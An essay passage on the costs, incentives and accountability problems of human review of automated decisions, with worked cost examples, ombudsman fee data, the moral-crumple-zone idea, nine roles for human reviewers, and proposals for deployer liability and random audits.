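The UK's data-protection regulator, the ICO, published a draft assessment of its new guidance on automated decisions in March. The assessment, *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026), lists record-keeping and handling people's requests among the continuing costs. It estimates that reading the guidance will cost each organisation £111, but does not estimate the cost of reviewing a decision.

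The UK's Financial Ombudsman Service, which settles disputes between consumers and financial firms, offers a better guide. Under its *Plans and Budget 2026/27*, firms pay £680 per case plus an industry-wide levy of £86 million. The service received 214,600 complaints in 2025/26, according to its *Financial Ombudsman resolved more than 220,000 cases in the last year*, so the levy adds about £400 per case, for a total of roughly £1,080. This is an estimate of what firms pay rather than a measured cost, and it is slightly too high because firms pay no fee for their first few cases each year. These disputes have also already been through the firm's own complaints process, so a simple internal review should cost much less.

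Suppose a review costs $150, perhaps two hours of a trained employee's time including overheads. In the earlier invented example, 2,700 people appealed, and the reviews reduced the number of errors by 450 on balance. The reviews would cost $405,000, or $900 for each error removed. The result is much worse in the other versions of the example, in which AI tools led more people to appeal or the system made only a tenth as many mistakes.

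| | Original example | With AI-written appeals | With a more accurate system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appeals | 2,700 | 9,200 | 2,070 |
| Cost of reviews | $405,000 | $1,380,000 | $310,500 |
| Effect on errors | 450 fewer | 520 fewer | 135 more |
| Cost per error removed on balance | $900 | About $2,650 | No reduction to pay for |

The extra appeals achieve even less than the average appeal. When AI tools raise the number of appeals from 2,700 to 9,200, the organisation spends another $975,000 to remove a net 70 more errors, or about $13,900 per error. But that figure treats a wrongful refusal and a wrongful grant as equally bad. The extra appeals also help 640 more wronged people, at about $1,520 each, which is cheap if they get their homes back.

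### Delay and weak claims

Delay can make a successful appeal useless. According to FIN's *FOS publishes annual report* (2026), the Financial Ombudsman Service resolved 77% of cases within six months. Nearly a quarter took longer, and few people can wait more than six months for a loan to replace the car they drive to work.

Suspending a decision during the review protects the person but moves the cost of delay to the other side. If an eviction review takes 45 days and the tenant stops paying rent of $1,500 a month, the landlord loses $2,250. A tenant who can't pay gains 45 days of housing from an appeal that is sure to fail, so suspension encourages people with no case to appeal. Requiring tenants to keep paying during the review would remove most of that incentive, but it would also shut out a tenant with a good case who can't afford the rent.

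Charging for appeals would discourage weak claims, but also poor people with strong ones. The Financial Ombudsman Service avoids this by charging only professional representatives, such as claims companies. Since April 2025 they have paid £250 for each case after their first ten in a year, according to City AM's *Banks ombudsman complaints slump after Treasury overhaul*. In the year before the charge, more than a third of representatives' cases were withdrawn or abandoned. The Service reports that this share fell to 19% in the first nine months after it.

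That is encouraging, although some of the abandoned complaints may have had merit. Total complaints also fell by 30%, but the service attributes most of that drop to motor finance and credit cards, so the charge can't explain all of it. A charge on representatives also doesn't deter weak appeals that people write themselves with a free chatbot.

### Who pays for a wrong refusal

The $405,000 appears in the organisation's accounts, but most of the harm from its mistakes falls on other people. The ICO says of automated decisions in general that individuals often suffer the delay, stress or unfair outcome when a system goes wrong. Economists call this kind of harm to others a negative externality.

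Suppose each wrong refusal in the original example costs the applicant $5,000 and the organisation $200 in lost profit, and each wrong grant costs the organisation $1,000. Review then has these effects:

| Effect of review | Organisation | Wrongly refused people |
|---|---|---|
| 2,700 reviews | Loses $405,000 | None |
| 640 wrong refusals corrected | Gains $128,000 | Gain $3,200,000 |
| 190 right refusals reversed | Loses $190,000 | None |
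| Total | Loses $467,000 | Gain $3,200,000 |

Review is worth about $2.7 million overall, but an organisation that considers only its own accounts won't offer it. Reviews also leave most of the harm uncorrected, because the 1,200 wrongly refused people who never appeal lose a total of $6 million, nearly 15 times what the reviews cost. If most people who don't appeal have little money or education, this harm falls mainly on those least able to bear it.

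Some organizations have a stronger incentive than others to review their decisions too little. A lender that refuses a good borrower loses some profit, so it has a modest reason to find the mistake. A health insurer that wrongly refuses a treatment saves the cost of that treatment. A benefits agency also saves money when it wrongly refuses a claim, and its claimants can't go elsewhere. The ICO's assessment cites a government estimate that algorithms for detecting benefit fraud could save £1.6 billion by 2030–31. The assessment describes the harm to people these systems wrongly flag but doesn't quantify it.

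The law can make this worse. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) describes how existing rules push people out of automated processes. Managers can cite their duty to shareholders when they cut reviewers. YouTube reportedly automates copyright takedowns partly because a human would be expected to consider whether the user had a right to use the material, which is complicated and expensive. California's rules instead encourage companies to involve a human, because doing so lets them avoid the rules.

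### Blaming the nearest human

Elish (2019) argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* that adding a human to a process can make the wrong person responsible for it. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In a *moral crumple zone*, the nearest human operator absorbs the blame for a system they could barely control, which protects the system's reputation.

Elish's main example is the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, a nuclear power plant in Pennsylvania. A relief valve stuck open and cooling water drained away, but the control room's instruments gave misleading information, so the operators concluded that there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Part of the reactor core melted. Managers had known for weeks about problems with a filter that helped start the accident. News reports nevertheless focused on human error, as did parts of the official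 inquiry's report, although the inquiry also found problems throughout the plant.

Something similar could happen to a reviewer who has ten minutes per file and upholds a refusal that causes a family to lose its home. If the case reaches the newspapers, the company can dismiss the reviewer and keep both the system and the ten-minute limit. Chiodo and colleagues (2025) argue in *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* that such arrangements often fail for reasons outside the human's control, and that the law should avoid making scapegoats of the people involved.

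Elish chose a few well-known accidents to illustrate the idea, so they don't show how often it happens. Decisions about loans or benefits also rarely produce a single dramatic failure with an operator at the controls. Sometimes people blame the algorithm instead, as Boris Johnson did when he called the A-level model "mutant". Blaming either the operator or the algorithm draws attention away from the people who chose the system and set the conditions for using it.

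### Nine jobs for a human

Crootof and colleagues think lawmakers too rarely specify what the human in an automated process is supposed to do. They describe nine possible roles, which the tenant's case can illustrate.

| Role | What the human does | In the tenant's case |
|---|---|---|
| Corrective | Catches errors, bias and unusual circumstances | Notices that a breach on file never happened |
| Resilience | Takes over or stops the system when it fails | Halts all decisions when the system starts rejecting everybody |
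| Justificatory | Gives reasons for the decision | Explains why the lease ended |
| Dignitary | Treats the person as more than a set of data | Hears the tenant out |
| Accountability | Takes legal or moral responsibility | Answers for a wrong decision |
| Stand-in | Shows that somebody has done something about the risks | Signs a form so that the company can say a human took part |
| Friction | Slows the process down | Delays evictions long enough for mistakes to come to light |
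| Warm body | Keeps a job that a machine might take | Stays employed as a lettings officer |
| Interface | Helps people deal with the system | Enters the tenant's details and passes on the result |

One person can have several of these roles, but each requires something different. To correct an error, a reviewer needs the power to change the result. To justify a decision, they need to understand how the system reached it, but they don't need the power to change it. Someone who is there only to take the blame has to be present.

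An organisation can therefore meet a vague requirement for human involvement by using someone who can't do the job lawmakers intended. After a lawsuit over its fraud-detection system, MiDAS, Michigan agreed to involve a human in every fraud finding. That would correct errors only if the humans were good at spotting them, and the officials who had worked with MiDAS before were often wrong.

### When a signature helps

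Having a person make the final decision adds accountability when that person has real control over it. Crootof and colleagues suggest that someone can fairly be held responsible for a final decision if they have the power, information, judgment and time to make it. A tenant can then ask a named reviewer how they weighed the new job, and the reviewer can't reply that the computer decided. If the reviewer ignored that evidence, the tenant has a specific failure to complain about.

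Without that control, a reviewer's signature can leave nobody responsible. The company says its reviewer made the decision, the reviewer says they relied on the system, and the developer says the system only gave advice. Each statement may be true. The tenant might have been better off if a machine had openly decided the case, because the company could not have blamed an employee.

Companies have also tried to avoid responsibility by blaming their AI. Air Canada's chatbot wrongly told a passenger that they could claim a discounted fare after the trip. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) recounts that the airline argued the chatbot was responsible for its own statements, and that a tribunal rejected the argument. Similarly, a reviewer's signature can make the reviewer answerable for how they did their job, but it shouldn't reduce what the company owes the person it wronged.

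### Making the deployer liable whoever decided

The law could make the deployer pay for a wrong decision, whether a human, an AI or both made it. The deployer would then gain nothing by adding a token reviewer. It would also have a reason to compare the cost of reviews with the cost of a better system or better data, and to choose whichever prevents more harm.

*Humans Outside the Loop* proposes a similar approach to harm from AI products, moving liability from the humans who use a system to those outside the process. One reason is that contracts can limit liability and distance the organisations that create AI products from the harm they cause. A tenant shouldn't have to work out whether the landlord, the software company or the data supplier was at fault. The landlord could pay the tenant and then recover the money from its suppliers.

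Making individual reviewers liable would be a mistake. Crootof and colleagues describe a worry that doctors may one day be sued if they depart from an AI's advice and a patient suffers. Doctors would then have good reason to follow the advice even when they doubted it. A reviewer who could be sued only for disagreeing with the system would behave the same way.

Deployer liability also has a serious weakness, because it usually depends on people making claims. In the invented example, review costs the organisation $467,000 and saves wronged people $3.2 million. If the organisation had to compensate wronged people who claimed, review would pay for itself only if at least 15% of the people the reviewer helps would otherwise have won compensation. The share could easily be lower because suing is much harder than appealing.

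Courts would also have to decide what counts as a wrong decision. A false record is easy to prove, but nobody can observe whether a refused borrower would have repaid. If lenders had to pay whenever a refusal looked doubtful, they might approve people who couldn't afford the loan. Liability also has less effect on public bodies because the money comes from taxpayers rather than the officials responsible, as it did for Robodebt's refunds and settlements. And compensation arrives too late for someone who needed the home or treatment they were refused.

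### Cheaper ways to review appeals

An organisation can grade reviews by how serious the harm is and whether it can be reversed, then spend more on the serious cases. Suppose 300 of the 2,700 appeals concern a home or a job. The organisation could spend $600 on each of these, enough for a full day's work, and $50 on each of the others. The total would be $300,000 instead of $405,000. Colorado's test of whether a review is commercially reasonable uses similar factors. Li and colleagues recommend placing checks on AI agents before they take irreversible actions.

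Deciding in advance which cases are serious is difficult. A $60 bill that is trivial to one patient is a week's food money for another, and the organisation has a reason to classify too many cases as minor. A wrong $10 charge repeated a million times is also a serious error, but a system that grades each appeal separately will never classify it as serious.

Another method is to check every appeal quickly and fully review only those that might succeed. Suppose the check costs $30 and sends 90% of the justified appeals and 40% of the others to full review. Reviewers then consider 1,480 cases, and the total cost falls to $303,000. They correct 576 wrong refusals instead of 640, so 64 more wrongly refused people lose their appeals. If reviewers still mistakenly reverse 10% of the correct refusals they see, they add 76 errors instead of 190, so review reduces the number of errors by 500 overall.

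That is probably too optimistic, because the weak appeals that pass a quick check are likely to be the most convincing ones. If they include all 190 that would have fooled the reviewer, review reduces errors by only 386. The quick check still lowers the cost of each error removed from $900 to about $785. But if few appeals pass it, the quick check decides most appeals, and most people get only the few minutes' attention that a full review was supposed to improve on.

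AI could do the first check instead. The safest version would let the AI grant appeals but never reject them, so a human would still decide every case the person might lose. If the AI granted 400 of the 800 justified appeals and 20 unjustified ones, reviewers would have 2,280 cases left. This would save only $63,000, before the cost of the AI, because most appeals in the example are unjustified. The 400 people with justified appeals would get a much faster answer, though.

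Letting the AI also reject hopeless appeals would save more, but it would make the AI's decision final in those cases. Even if the AI could only grant appeals, reviewers could be biased by knowing that it had declined to grant every appeal they received. The screening system may also share the original system's faults if it uses the same data. Colorado's August draft would probably rule out this kind of screening because it bans automated help.

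### Checking cases that nobody challenged

None of these methods helps people who don't appeal. An organisation could reach some of them by taking a random sample of unchallenged cases and deciding them again. In the example, 37,300 people don't appeal, and about 3.2% of them were wrongly refused. A sample of 1,000 would include about 32 wrong refusals.

At $150 each, those reviews would cost $150,000. A reviewer with the same accuracy as before would reverse about 26 wrong refusals and about 97 right ones. The reversal rate would be about 12%, nearly four times the true error rate. Random checks therefore need much more careful reviewers than appeals do, preferably two who work separately and ask the person for documents. Random checks also reach too few people to be a good way to help individuals, so they work better as an audit of the system.

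Random checks could also fix the main weakness of liability. If a regulator checked 1% of refusals and charged 100 times the harm for each confirmed mistake, an organisation would pay on average for the harm from all its mistakes, including those nobody reported. But the penalty for a mistake that caused $5,000 of harm would be $500,000, which could bankrupt a small landlord who was unlucky enough to have that mistake checked. Checking more refusals would allow smaller penalties, which would be fairer, but it would cost the regulator more.

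An independent ombudsman keeps organisations from judging their own mistakes. The Financial Ombudsman Service is free to consumers, and its final decisions bind the firm if the consumer accepts them. Firms pay a fee for most cases, which gives them a reason to settle good complaints early. But a firm may also pay a bad £200 claim to avoid a £680 fee.

Ombudsmen are most useful when people have good reason to distrust the organisation's own reviewers. They are too slow for urgent decisions unless someone can suspend the outcome, and a surge in complaints can slow them further. They also depend on people coming forward, usually after a complaint to the organisation has failed. An ombudsman with the power to open a random sample of files could find some of the people who never complained.
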